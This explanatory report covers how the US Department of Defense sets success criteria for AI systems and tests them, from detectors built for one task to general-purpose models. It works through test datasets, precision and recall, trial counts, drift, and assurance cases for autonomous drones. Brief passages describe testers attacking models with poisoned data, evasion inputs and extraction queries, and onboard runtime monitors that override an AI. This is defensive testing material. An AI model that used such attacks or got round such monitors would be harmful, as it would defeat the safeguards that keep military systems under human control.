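# Setting success criteria for military AI: task-specific systems and general-purpose models

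## How the US military decides that a system works

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery, recognise targets, summarise reports and plan operations. Before they rely on such a system, someone has to set success criteria, which state what counts as working and how to show it. Each criterion specifies a measure, a threshold and test conditions, as in "finds at least 90 of every 100 vehicles in daylight video shot from 3,000 metres". "Finds vehicles reliably" is too vague to be a criterion, because two people could watch the same trial and disagree about the result.

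The US Department of Defense has tested weapons against stated requirements for decades, and much of the argument about military AI is about how far that procedure can be applied to it. In September 2025, President Donald Trump authorised "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department. His executive order, the White House's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), leaves the older name in force wherever a statute uses it. In July 2026, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 to pass a defence bill that would write the new name into law (Freking, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, 2026).

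### From a commander's need to a fielding decision

The steps are easiest to follow in an invented case. A commander wants to know quickly when enemy vehicles gather near a river crossing, and the analysts who watch the drone video cannot keep up. Nobody can yet test whether a system meets this need, because "quickly" could mean a minute or an hour, and "vehicles" could include bicycles.

Officials therefore turn the need into a requirement. For each measure they set a threshold, which is the least they will accept, and usually an objective, which is a better value they would like to reach. The detector might have to find 90% of military vehicles in daylight and light rain, raise no more than one false alarm in every ten images, and alert an analyst within a minute. (All the numbers here are made up.)

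Testers have a say at this stage. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that took effect that December, requires the programme manager, who answers for a system's cost, schedule and performance, to set up a test team at the start of the programme. The team includes operational testers, future users, intelligence staff, requirements staff and, where the system calls for them, specialists in AI and statistics. They must check that each requirement is measurable, testable, justified, achievable and relevant to the mission. A requirement to find every vehicle in all weather would probably fail because no system could meet it, and one for 90% accuracy on pictures of civilian car parks would fail because it is irrelevant to the mission, even if it is easy to test.

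Next the team writes a test and evaluation master plan, which sets out the objectives, methods, responsible organisations, timetable, costs and known limitations of all planned testing. Its central table is called the integrated decision support key. According to the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), this table matches each upcoming decision about the programme with the measures and evaluation criteria the system must meet first, and with the data needed to make the decision. The vehicle detector might need to reach 70% on recorded video before the Department pays for a field prototype, and the full 90% in a field trial before any unit receives it.

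Under guidance collected in the Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a reference page from the school that trains the Department's buyers, programme offices copy the plan's thresholds from the requirements documents and add entry and exit criteria for each phase of testing. Parts of that guidance are based on a 2020 instruction that the 2024 one partly replaced, but the principle is the same in both. Putting the thresholds in an approved plan makes it hard for anyone to choose easier ones after seeing the results.

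Testing then comes in three forms, described in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

- Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. Contractors and government testers look for faults and check the design against its technical requirements. For the detector, this means running it on stored video and counting hits, misses and false alarms.
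- Operational testing asks whether the system serves its mission. Independent government testers give it to typical users in realistic conditions. Ordinary analysts would use the detector on a normal shift, with poor connections, camouflage and an opposing force trying to hide.
- Live fire testing examines what happens under attack, and what the system's own weapons do to a target. Testers fire real munitions or realistic substitutes at a system in its combat configuration. The 2024 instruction extends the idea to cyberattack and electronic jamming, which are the likelier threats to a piece of software.

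Operational testing happens more than once. Testers may assess early prototypes, then run an initial operational test on a version that represents what units will receive, and run follow-on tests after the system is modified, its performance drops or its mission changes. The Department of Defense calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems because they may change faster than hardware such as tanks.

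Several rules protect the result. A contractor's employees may take part in an operational test only in roles they would also fill in a real deployment, so the engineers who built the detector cannot help the analysts run it unless they would do so in war. For programmes under the Pentagon's central oversight, testers need agreement before they depart from the approved plan. If they lose required data or fail to collect it, the test stays incomplete unless the director of operational testing waives the requirement.

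After the test, the testers report the conditions, methods, limitations, data and findings, with recommendations. The report goes to the programme manager and the head of the military service in time for the next decision. For programmes under central oversight, the Pentagon's test office analyses the data separately and sends its own report to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress. A major weapons programme may not go beyond a small first production run until that report is submitted. The rule requires the report but not a favourable verdict, and the official who makes the decision can still accept a system with known faults if the need is pressing enough.

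Outsiders now see less of this evidence. The Pentagon's test office took all its public reports off its website, and two Democrats in Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, protested in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

Not every purchase follows the full sequence. The Department has six acquisition pathways, and the one for software is much quicker than the one for ships and aircraft. A software programme has to deliver a first effective version within a year of committing funds, and new capabilities at least annually after that. Operational testers on this pathway watch the developers' tests as they run, and do more separate testing of a new feature the more a mission depends on it.

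The Department of Defense is under pressure to move even faster. GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Programme offices often blame testing for such delays. GAO's auditors mostly disagree. They say that programmes begin with optimistic assumptions, and that testing shows those assumptions to be wrong. They wanted testers involved earlier and more often. The Department's leaders have chosen a somewhat different remedy, and its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, includes a section headed "Reduce Test Oversight".

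### What operational tests judge

Testers reach a judgement on up to four qualities, which the Department of Defense defines in its 2024 instruction.

Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions despite enemy action, crowded airwaves and legal limits on where it may operate. The definition concerns the unit's performance, so a detector could find 95% of vehicles without helping the unit, for instance because analysts receive so many alerts that they stop reading them.

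Operational suitability is the degree to which people can put the system into the field and keep it working there. It includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training, supply and the fit between the system and its users. The Department's companion manual on test plans adds user workload, "capacity for responsible use" and users' trust in the system. All of these matter for AI. For example, analysts will pass on a detector's mistakes if they trust it too much and redo its work if they trust it too little.

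Survivability covers whether the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Testers ask how easily an enemy can reach the system, how badly a hit damages it and how fast it recovers. For an AI model, the attack might be an image designed to fool it.

Lethality is how well a weapon can destroy or disable its target, and testers consider collateral damage when they assess it. A detector that only alerts analysts has no lethality to test, but one that feeds a missile's guidance is part of a weapon, so its errors count when testers assess the missile's lethality.

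A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single accuracy figure is limited evidence that it works. That figure is usually a technical measure from developmental testing, and operational testing exists largely because systems that scored well on technical measures have not always been useful.

### Who does what

Several offices are responsible for testing, so that the people who want a programme to succeed are not the only ones who judge it.

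The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's office) oversees operational and live fire testing across the Department. The director keeps a list of programmes that need central oversight, approves their test plans and reports on them independently to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Much of this authority comes from statute, so a Secretary cannot abolish it alone. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes cuts in 2025 that left the office with far fewer staff to do this work.

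A separate, smaller office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. In the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, it describes itself as offering guidance, oversight and expertise to programmes across the Department. The Under Secretary approves the developmental test strategy for one category of the largest programmes, but the role is advisory for other programmes under oversight.

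The military services, not these two offices, run most of the tests. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center plan and conduct the operational tests. Each agency reports directly to the chief of its service, which keeps it out of the programme manager's chain of command.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the newest of the group, issues guidance on how to define requirements for AI-enabled systems, make those requirements testable and test them. It also works with the two oversight offices on shared tools. Its chief reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until 2025. In August of that year, the Department moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The Under Secretary also supervises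 the office that oversees developmental testing.

### Two kinds of model

This procedure assumes that someone can say what the system is for, which is easy with some AI. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, includes models that detect and identify objects in imagery and video, so that commands can locate them and analysts can turn to unusual activity in near real time. Such a model is task-specific, meaning that its makers trained it and the military bought it for one defined job. The hypothetical vehicle detector is a simple example. Its job determines what to measure (vehicles found and missed), the test conditions (the places and weather in which units will fly) and who should take part in the trial.

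Google's Gemini, by contrast, is a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model. Google trained it on a broad range of data, and it can do many tasks that Google never listed. Officers might ask it to summarise a maintenance log, translate a captured letter, draft an order or write a short computer program. A tester setting a threshold for Gemini would have to decide which of these tasks it applied to, and a good score on translation would be little evidence that Gemini could draft an order well. The Department's manual on operational testing of AI, also from December 2024, excludes generative AI, which includes Gemini.

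Testers can give a test a definite subject again by focusing on a use case, meaning one specific task, user and setting in which people employ a model. Officials told GAO that the Department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A single general-purpose model can have many use cases, and its users can create a new one just by typing a question.

### Permission to run is not proof of performance

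Before software runs on a government network, it needs a formal permission called an authority to operate. This permission depends on whether the software protects its data, controls who can log in, and avoids giving intruders a way in. An official reviews the security evidence and accepts the remaining risk on the Department's behalf.

Security certification does not show that the software is good at its job. The vehicle detector could pass every security check and still miss half the vehicles. Showing that it helps analysts find more vehicles requires different evidence from showing that it is secure, and usually different experts. Certification does not even replace security testing. The Defense Acquisition University advises that it can be a useful condition for starting cybersecurity tests, but "does not obviate the need for T&E" (test and evaluation).

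The confusion is more likely with a general-purpose model. Permission to run Gemini could make thousands of functions available at once, whereas permission to run the detector makes only one available. A user who finds Gemini on an official network may reasonably assume that someone has checked it for their task. How the Department buys a model may also matter. When it buys a service, testers focus mainly on whether the service resists cyberattack and works with other systems. For a model that a company hosts and sells as a service, the Department could therefore have good evidence about its security but very little about the quality of its answers.

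There are three main views on how the military should fill that gap. The first is that nobody should put a model to military use until someone has defined the task and set a threshold for it. The second is that the military can acquire a general-purpose model without a single defined task, but should then assess each use case separately and require stronger evidence where mistakes would do more harm. The third is that the military should field models quickly and learn what works by measuring their use. The Department's January 2026 AI strategy is closest to this third view, since it stresses speed and metrics of mission impact.

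## How criteria are set and tested for a task-specific model

For task-specific models, the US military has a written procedure that runs from the first requirement to monitoring in the field. Its core is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which people who run operational tests of AI-enabled systems must follow. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published two months later, advises government teams that test systems during development and explains the reasons for much of what the manual requires. Its checklist has four steps: checking the data, checking the model, testing the whole system with the model in it, and monitoring the system once units are using it.

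Suppose the Army wants to find mobile missile launchers in aerial photographs. A contractor offers a detector that takes one image at a time and reports whether it contains a launcher. (The detector and all its numbers are invented.)

### Requirements that a test can settle

The Army's requirement should describe the task, finding launchers, without mentioning AI. The Department of Defense treats the use of AI as a design choice, so a contractor may try to do the job with older software.

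Testers then ask whether any test could show that a system meets the requirement. Requirements that compare the system with people are often hard to test. "Detects targets as well as humans" doesn't specify whether the machine must match the best analyst or an average one, or whether it must do so on average or only at its best. Analysts also differ from each other, and small changes in an image can change a model's answers, so neither side of the comparison is constant.

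A usable requirement might be that the system "finds at least 85% of launchers, with false alarms on no more than 5% of empty images, in daylight, from 3,000 to 6,000 metres, over desert and open farmland". The second half describes the operating envelope, the range of conditions within which the system is meant to work. The requirement doesn't cover performance outside that range.

A clear requirement can still cost too much to test. An aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude, so testers can measure a few points and estimate what happens between them. A machine-learning model's performance often doesn't change smoothly, so testers need many more points to cover the same range of conditions. The guidebook therefore asks testers to judge early whether a test programme is feasible and affordable, while officials can still drop a terrain or a season from the requirement.

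Fixing criteria too early can also hinder development. Developers usually train several models before they find a satisfactory one, and the Department of Defense warns against writing evaluation criteria into a request for proposals too soon. It also expects some trade-offs during development, in which a surplus on one threshold makes up for a shortfall on another, provided the mission still succeeds. This flexibility is sensible, but it weakens the protection that an approved test plan gives. Trade-offs are much safer if users agree to them before the final test rather than after it.

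### Four sets of data

A model can do very well on images it has already seen, partly by memorising them, so its score on those images is poor evidence of how it will handle new ones. The Department of Defense's manual therefore separates the data into four sets.

- **Training dataset.** Developers use these images to teach the model. They may be real or synthetic, meaning made by a computer. Nobody may use them to judge operational performance.
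- **Validation dataset.** Developers check progress on these images during training and adjust the model's settings, such as the number of layers in its network. The images come from the same population as the training images.
- **Test dataset.** Developers and government testers share these images and run the finished model on them, so that both sides measure the same thing.
- **Independent test dataset.** Developers never see these images, and none of them appears in the other three sets. Testers build the set around existing scenarios, such as those the Department uses for defence planning. They include faulty inputs and conditions that the training images lack.

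The independent test dataset is the procedure's most important safeguard against inflated scores. A contractor who can see the test images can unintentionally tune the detector to them by training fifty versions and submitting the one that scores best. To prevent this, the test agency withholds the images, with help from a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager appoints to look after the test data. Under the manual, the dataset should also grow over time to cover more of the conditions the system will meet.

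Choosing these images takes judgement. The test shows little about new conditions if they closely resemble the training images, but if they are too different, the detector fails and testers learn hardly anything from it. The manual calls for test agencies to set measures of adequacy, such as how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, researchers are still working out how to measure similarity between datasets, and experts will probably have to judge by eye whether early data fit the expected conditions. The value of an independent test therefore depends on how well someone has predicted where the launchers will be and how their crews will hide them.

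The labels need checking as well. If an image of a fuel truck is labelled "launcher", a detector that correctly reports no launcher is marked wrong. Testers also look for signs that an enemy has tampered with the data, and for categories that appear too often. Such an excess can cause what engineers call "giraffing", named after models that saw so many giraffes in training that they report them in pictures without any. A detector whose training images nearly all contained launchers could likewise report launchers that aren't there. In February 2025 the Department required programmes to verify and validate such data, but had no official guidance on how to comply.

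### Accuracy, precision and recall

The manual requires each programme's test plan to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Testers calculate all three by counting right and wrong answers. Suppose they run the launcher detector on 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a launcher.

| | Detector reports a launcher | Detector reports no launcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Launcher present (200 images)** | 170 found | 30 missed |
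| **No launcher present (800 images)** | 40 false alarms | 760 correctly cleared |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right:

accuracy = (found + correctly cleared) ÷ all images = (170 + 760) ÷ 1,000 = 93%

Precision is the share of the detector's alerts that are real:

precision = found ÷ (found + false alarms) = 170 ÷ (170 + 40) = 81%

Recall is the share of the launchers that the detector finds:

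recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 170 ÷ (170 + 30) = 85%

An analyst who has just received an alert cares about precision, the chance that the alert is worth acting on. A commander who fears a missile attack cares more about recall. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, and here most of the 93% comes from empty images that the detector correctly cleared.

One in five of these test images contained a launcher. In the field, launchers are likely to be much rarer. Suppose only one image in 100 contains one, and the detector still finds 85% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty images (40 out of 800 in the test). Out of 10,000 images, 100 contain a launcher, and the detector finds 85 of them. It also raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 empty images.

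precision = 85 ÷ (85 + 495) = about 15%

The share of alerts that are correct falls from four in five in the test to about one in seven in the field, although the detector has not changed.

Accuracy does not reveal this, and rises from 93% to about 95% because there are more empty images to clear. A detector that never reported a launcher would be useless but would score 99%. The guidebook gives a similar example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and would be almost perfectly accurate.

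The relationship holds for any detector of this kind. If *p* is the share of images that contain a launcher:

precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false alarm rate × (1 − *p*))

The contractor would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% to get back to 81% precision when *p* is 1%. A criterion such as "precision of at least 80%" is incomplete unless it states how common launchers are in the test. It is usually better to set thresholds for recall and the false alarm rate, then calculate the precision analysts can expect in each theatre. Those two rates do not depend directly on how rare launchers are, although they depend on what the images look like.

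### Matching the measure to the mission

Someone still has to decide how many misses and false alarms are tolerable. The manual calls for testers to map the model's capabilities to the requirements of the system and its mission, so that the unit that will use the model can understand what a score means.

The Department of Defense guidebook uses a hypothetical chemical weapons detector to show what happens without this step. The device samples the air, and the contractor is rewarded for a high probability of detecting an attack. Training therefore penalises missed attacks heavily, and the model learns to sound the alarm more and more readily. It may achieve an excellent detection rate but raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. The guidebook calls this sort of mismatch a common failure in the use of machine learning.

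For the launcher detector, the Army could set the maximum false-alarm rate according to how many alerts its analysts have time to check. Suppose 10,000 images arrive daily and the analysts can check 200 alerts. The detector produces 580, so most would go unread. If it keeps finding 85 launchers a day, it can produce at most 115 false alarms, a rate of just under 1.2%. This limit would rise if the Army hired more analysts. The Army must also ask the commander whether missing 15 of every 100 launchers is acceptable. If it isn't, the recall threshold has to rise, which usually brings more false alarms.

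Developers can often make this trade by moving a cut-off. Many detectors give each image a score and report a launcher when the score is high enough, so a lower cut-off catches more launchers but also mistakes more fuel trucks for launchers. A receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate, shows all the available combinations. The guidebook suggests that developers also train several trial models, each with different penalties for the two errors, to find out which combinations are possible before users choose.

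Single scores that combine the measures tend to hide the choice. The best known is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.83 in the 1,000-image test

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but few commanders would, so the model with the best F1 score may well be the wrong one to field. According to the guidebook, the wrong metric can do more harm than no metric. Testers should therefore find out what measure the developers are maximising in training and what the contract pays for, and alert the programme manager if either conflicts with the mission.

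### How many trials are enough

Neither the manual nor the guidebook sets a standard number of trials. The manual calls for scientific rigour and robust statistics, and leaves each test team to work out how many trials it needs.

The detector found 170 of the 200 launchers, or 85%, but another 200 images would probably have given a slightly different count. By a standard margin-of-error calculation, the result is compatible with a true recall of about 79% to 89%. If the requirement is 85%, the Army therefore still does not know whether the detector meets it.

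Testers need more trials to show that an error rate is very low. Suppose the Army wanted to show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 100 trials. A system that just misses this standard, with a true failure rate of exactly 1%, has a 0.99 chance of getting through one trial without failing and a 0.99^*n* chance of getting through *n* trials in a row. That chance is just above 5% for 298 trials and 4.95% for 299. So if a system completes 299 trials without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, because a system with an error rate of 1% or higher would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so.

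To support a claim that the error rate is below a given limit, the number of trials needed without a failure is roughly three divided by that limit. A limit of 10% requires 29 trials, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. If one failure is allowed, a limit of 1% requires 473 trials instead of about 300.

Good systems can also fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% comfortably meets the requirement but would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. A contractor with a good product should prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

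All of this assumes that every trial is an independent, random draw from the conditions in which units will use the system. The system must stay the same throughout, and testers must know the right answer each time. These assumptions are easy to break:

- If a drone films one parked launcher for ten seconds at 30 frames per second, it collects 300 images, but they amount to little more than one trial.
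- Images from a test range in Nevada support a claim about Nevada. They support a claim about forests in winter only if the detector behaves the same way there, which nobody knows without testing it.
- An overall error rate below 1% could conceal a rate of 50% in snow, if snow made up only a small share of the trials.
- Launcher crews do not pick their hiding places at random. Once they learn what the detector misses, they will do more of it.

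Testers can set a separate criterion for each important condition, but the number of trials required grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, by day and by night, with and without camouflage, make 16 combinations. Supporting a claim of less than 1% error in each would take 299 error-free trials per combination, or 4,784 in total. The Department of Defense also notes that a dataset can be statistically representative of the field and still be unsuitable, because it contains too few of the rare cases on which a mission depends. If one image in 100 contains a launcher, the Army would have to collect about 30,000 random images to get 299 with launchers.

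According to the guidebook, sampling may also not be enough for machine learning. Standard experimental design tests selected points and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. The guidebook says these methods tend to make machine learning systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour. It recommends describing average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can use planned samples to estimate the average, but to find the worst case they search for failures on purpose and let each result guide the next test. A tester who finds that the detector misses launchers beside long shadows would then try longer shadows, different angles and a lower sun.

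Failures found by deliberate search cannot be used to estimate an error rate, however many there are, and a search that finds none does not count towards the 299. The guidebook acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its methods can still support a narrower claim about one version of a model under stated conditions, with a list of known weaknesses.

### The model alone, then the model in use

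Testers first run the model by itself on labelled images. This is quick and largely automatic, so the team can repeat it each time the developers retrain the model. Under the Department of Defense's manual, training and checking may be repeated until the model reaches the performance set in the requirements process. Testers must also allow for chance, since two training runs on the same images can produce somewhat different models.

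They then test the model inside the complete system, as the manual requires. A detector that did well on a contractor's servers may do worse on a drone. Engineers often compress a model to fit a smaller computer, which can change its answers, as can a dirty lens. Some systems contain several models, such as one that detects vehicles and another that tracks them, and a small error in the first can cause a large one in the second, so testers have to look at what an error leads to as well as how often it occurs.

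The system includes its users. Suppose analysts wrongly dismiss one in ten of the detector's correct alerts. If they find no other launchers themselves, the model's recall of 85% becomes a recall of 76.5% for the analysts and the model together. They might also do better than the model, by spotting launchers that it missed. Only a trial with analysts can show which. The manual has operational testers examine several things about users:

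- whether they can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope
- whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time
- how quickly the system responds and how much work it can handle
- whether the instructions are good enough to operate and maintain it

Test results depend partly on who uses the system. The Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office advises programmes to evaluate their training with representative service members rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" (hand-picked) crews. A hand-picked crew may catch mistakes that a tired analyst in an ordinary unit would miss. The office also recommends measuring whether users' trust matches the system's performance in different conditions. If a detector makes its errors in haze, for example, an analyst would be right to doubt it there and trust it in clear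 desert.

Operational testers also assess the model's safety, its security, and how well people can interpret its decisions, and they assess it against the Department's five ethical principles for AI. Live fire testers try poisoned training data, inputs altered to fool the model (evasion), and repeated questions to draw out what it has learned.

Sometimes the government cannot access the model separately because the contractor has sealed it inside a larger product. The guidebook advises testers to then test the whole system for failures typical of machine learning, such as large reactions to small changes in the input. Testers can find faults this way, but it is much harder to tell whether the model, the camera or the software between them caused them.

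### Cards, contracts and access

The manual requires the test plan to include two short documents that help testers decide what to examine. A data card explains where a dataset came from, when and why it was collected, what its labels mean, how developers changed it, and what limits or risks they know about. A model card describes the model's intended uses, known weaknesses, and measured performance in relevant conditions.

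A data card might show that all the launcher images date from summer, and testers would then add winter ones. A model card might state that recall falls at dusk. Because the developers write the cards, testers should treat them as leads to follow up rather than as a substitute for testing, though the Department of Defense regards a detailed model card as a good sign about the contractor.

To check the claims in the cards, testers need access that only a contract can guarantee. The Department of Defense's manual directs test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give testers access to the training and validation data, the model's design, its trained parameters (the numbers it learned from the data) and its training settings. The access should be detailed enough for testers to evaluate the developer's performance results.

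Without access to the training data, testers cannot confirm that their test images are independent of it. If the contractor bought the same satellite photographs that the test agency chose, the detector would be tested on images it was trained on, which could inflate its score.

This access is easy to lose by accident. The Department of Defense notes that most standard contract language predates the surge in machine learning. The word "data" in a contract may not cover training images, and "software" may not cover the trained model. Under the main federal purchasing rules, the usual presumption is that the government will not pay for data. Contractors often regard training data and methods as valuable property, especially if they have generated their own synthetic images.

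The guidebook suggests that programmes could ask for bids with different levels of access. Testers could then estimate how much testing time and money each level would save, and the programme manager could compare the savings with the contractor's price. This is a good idea because it lets the programme justify paying for a specific level of access instead of making a vague demand for openness. But it depends on involving testers before the contract is signed, when the programme may not yet have a test team.

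### Drift and retesting

A detector can get worse even if no one changes it, for example when the Army sends it to a new region, the seasons change, or launcher crews start using different netting. The guidebook uses the term "drift" for a model's loss of performance as conditions become less like those in its training data.

Testers usually look for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training and test data. A statistical comparison can quickly flag that new images are darker or contain more forest, but it cannot show how many launchers the detector is now missing. Finding that out requires someone to establish the right answer for a sample of the new images, which may take weeks in a war or never be possible.

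Drift is also hard to detect if the system does not record the model's inputs and outputs. No single mission needs these recordings, and they take up storage and power, so designers are likely to leave them out unless testers argue for them early.

The Department of Defense's manual requires the programme manager to plan for further testing before the system is fielded. The plan must include the criteria that will trigger new operational or live fire tests. A monitoring plan must also identify changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing, and the test plan must list the measures that testers must re-evaluate as the system and the threat change. New sensors, new data feeds and deliberate updates to the model could all be reasons to retest. Test organisations support ways to deal with problems in the meantime, such as automatic alerts and the ability to restore an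 earlier version.

The manual leaves each programme to set its own triggers for retesting. For the launcher detector, the Army might retest after any retraining, after any change of camera, and whenever a monthly check of 300 newly labelled launcher images shows recall below 80%. These triggers are also success criteria, and vague ones cause the same trouble as vague requirements. "Retest if performance degrades significantly" would let someone who doesn't want to pay for a test decide that none is needed.

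The Department of Defense advises against shrinking or closing the test team once a machine learning system is in service, although programmes commonly do this with conventional systems. The team is still needed because a retrained model may have to go through the data checks, model tests and system tests again.

### Extending the method to autonomous systems

The launcher detector only sends alerts, and an analyst decides what to do about them. Suppose the Army puts it on a drone that chooses its own route and decides when to take a closer look. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control. It keeps the separate datasets and the measures of accuracy, precision and recall, and adds methods for judging decisions and actions. Because no operator is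 in constant control, more of the responsibility for safety passes from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

Requirements should specify which decisions the machine will make, what information it needs, how to tell a good decision from a bad one, and the conditions in which it will make them. For a drone flying a search pattern, one decision is whether to leave the pattern to inspect a suspicious shape. The drone needs data on its fuel, its position and nearby threats. A good decision might be one that lets it identify the shape and still have enough fuel to get home.

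It would be impossible to test every situation in which the drone might have to choose. The guidebook recommends starting with the detector and its camera, then testing everything the drone uses to perceive its surroundings, then the whole aircraft, and finally groups of aircraft. At each stage, testers alternate between simulations and flights. They first run huge numbers of cheap simulations to find the conditions in which the system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. They then use their few expensive flights to test the conditions in between, where results are most informative. If a flight contradicts the simulations, they look for the flaw in the simulator, fix it and run the simulations again.

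The flights are essential to this method. A billion simulated missions give a very precise estimate of how the drone performs in the simulator, but only real tests can show how well that estimate predicts its performance in the real world.

The guidebook also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding hazards. A team lists the losses it wants to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It then asks how each command could cause harm if it were given too early, too late, for too long or when it should not be given, or if it were not given when needed, and works out what could lead to each of these errors. In a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, which the Department of Defense describes, experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness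 and safety processes, but the team still found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear rules for handing control between human and machine. The findings led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. This is one case with no comparison group, and the method's results depend heavily on who applies it.

Another safeguard is runtime assurance, in which a separate onboard monitor checks what the AI is doing and overrides it before it does something unsafe. The monitor might turn the drone back whenever it approaches a border. If testers have validated the monitor, the September guidebook accepts weaker evidence about the AI itself, since the monitor limits the damage a bad decision can do. The February guidebook is more cautious, because the monitor and the AI together form a more complicated system with new ways to fail. Testers have to show that the monitor detects danger in time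 and that control passes smoothly from the AI to the monitor and back.

With so many kinds of evidence, a table of thresholds is no longer enough to support a decision. The September guidebook recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "the drone will stay inside its assigned area", and breaks it into smaller claims about navigation, the monitor and the radio link until each is specific enough for a test or an analysis to support. The team also records and answers possible objections, known as "defeaters", such as that an enemy could jam the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. Assurance cases take a lot of work and can become hard to follow, and someone still has to judge the argument. But they show a decision-maker which claims rest on flight tests and which on simulation alone.

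Some failures will escape all of these methods. Showing with 95% confidence that a drone makes a disastrous decision less than once in 10,000 missions would take nearly 30,000 missions without such a decision, and no programme will fly that many before fielding. The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends that programmes write down the acceptable range of behaviour in advance, then keep testing after units receive the system, with continuous monitoring and teams who try to make it fail. It also admits that current policy does not always support continuous testing and that contracts for it can be difficult to arrange.

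## The case for requiring a defined task before any military use

An assurance case starts from a claim about a stated use, so nobody can write one for a model whose use is unknown. Some safety engineers conclude that armed forces should not rely on such a model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has developed this view in two co-written papers. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued that commercial general-purpose models open military systems to new kinds of attack, and that armed forces may have to keep those models separate from military systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with weaker ones that keep the old names. Both papers are mainly about intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where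 a mistake can kill someone.

### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Suppose a targeting team wants a language model to translate intercepted radio messages. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

Safety engineers would begin with what Khlaaf and colleagues call a "scoped and falsifiable claim". One such claim is that "when analysts use the model on Arabic radio messages in this region, a wrong address reaches the targeting team no more than once in ten years on average". Several wrong addresses in the first year would refute it.

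The engineers then carry out a hazard analysis, a search for ways the system could cause harm, including when it works as designed. The model might misread a house number, drop the word "not", or invent a sentence where the recording is unclear.

Someone also has to set a threshold for tolerable risk, in this case one wrong address in ten years, before the test results arrive. Finally, the engineers collect evidence strong enough to show that the system meets that threshold and present it in a safety case. A safety case is an assurance case that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined environment.

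The threshold determines how much evidence they need. Suppose the model produces 50 wrong addresses a year, and a linguist checks every address before it goes to the team. To meet the threshold, the linguist can miss only a small share of the errors:

0.1 errors a year ÷ 50 errors a year = 0.2%

Engineers often express such a target as a Safety Integrity Level (SIL). On the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a SIL 1 safeguard fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which fails 0.001% to 0.01% of the time. The linguist's check falls in SIL 2. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the check misses fewer than 0.2% of errors, testers would need to give the linguist about 1,500 wrong addresses, and the linguist would have to catch every one.

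Nobody could do this calculation for a model with no stated use, because they would not know how many addresses it would translate or what would happen if it got one wrong.

### Aviation's figures

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, has used this approach for decades. Its guidance for aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one accepted way to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. Failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

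| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

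The maker first defines what each system is for, then works out what would happen if it failed. Those consequences determine which row of the table applies and how thorough the analysis must be. For the last row, the maker must also show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe.

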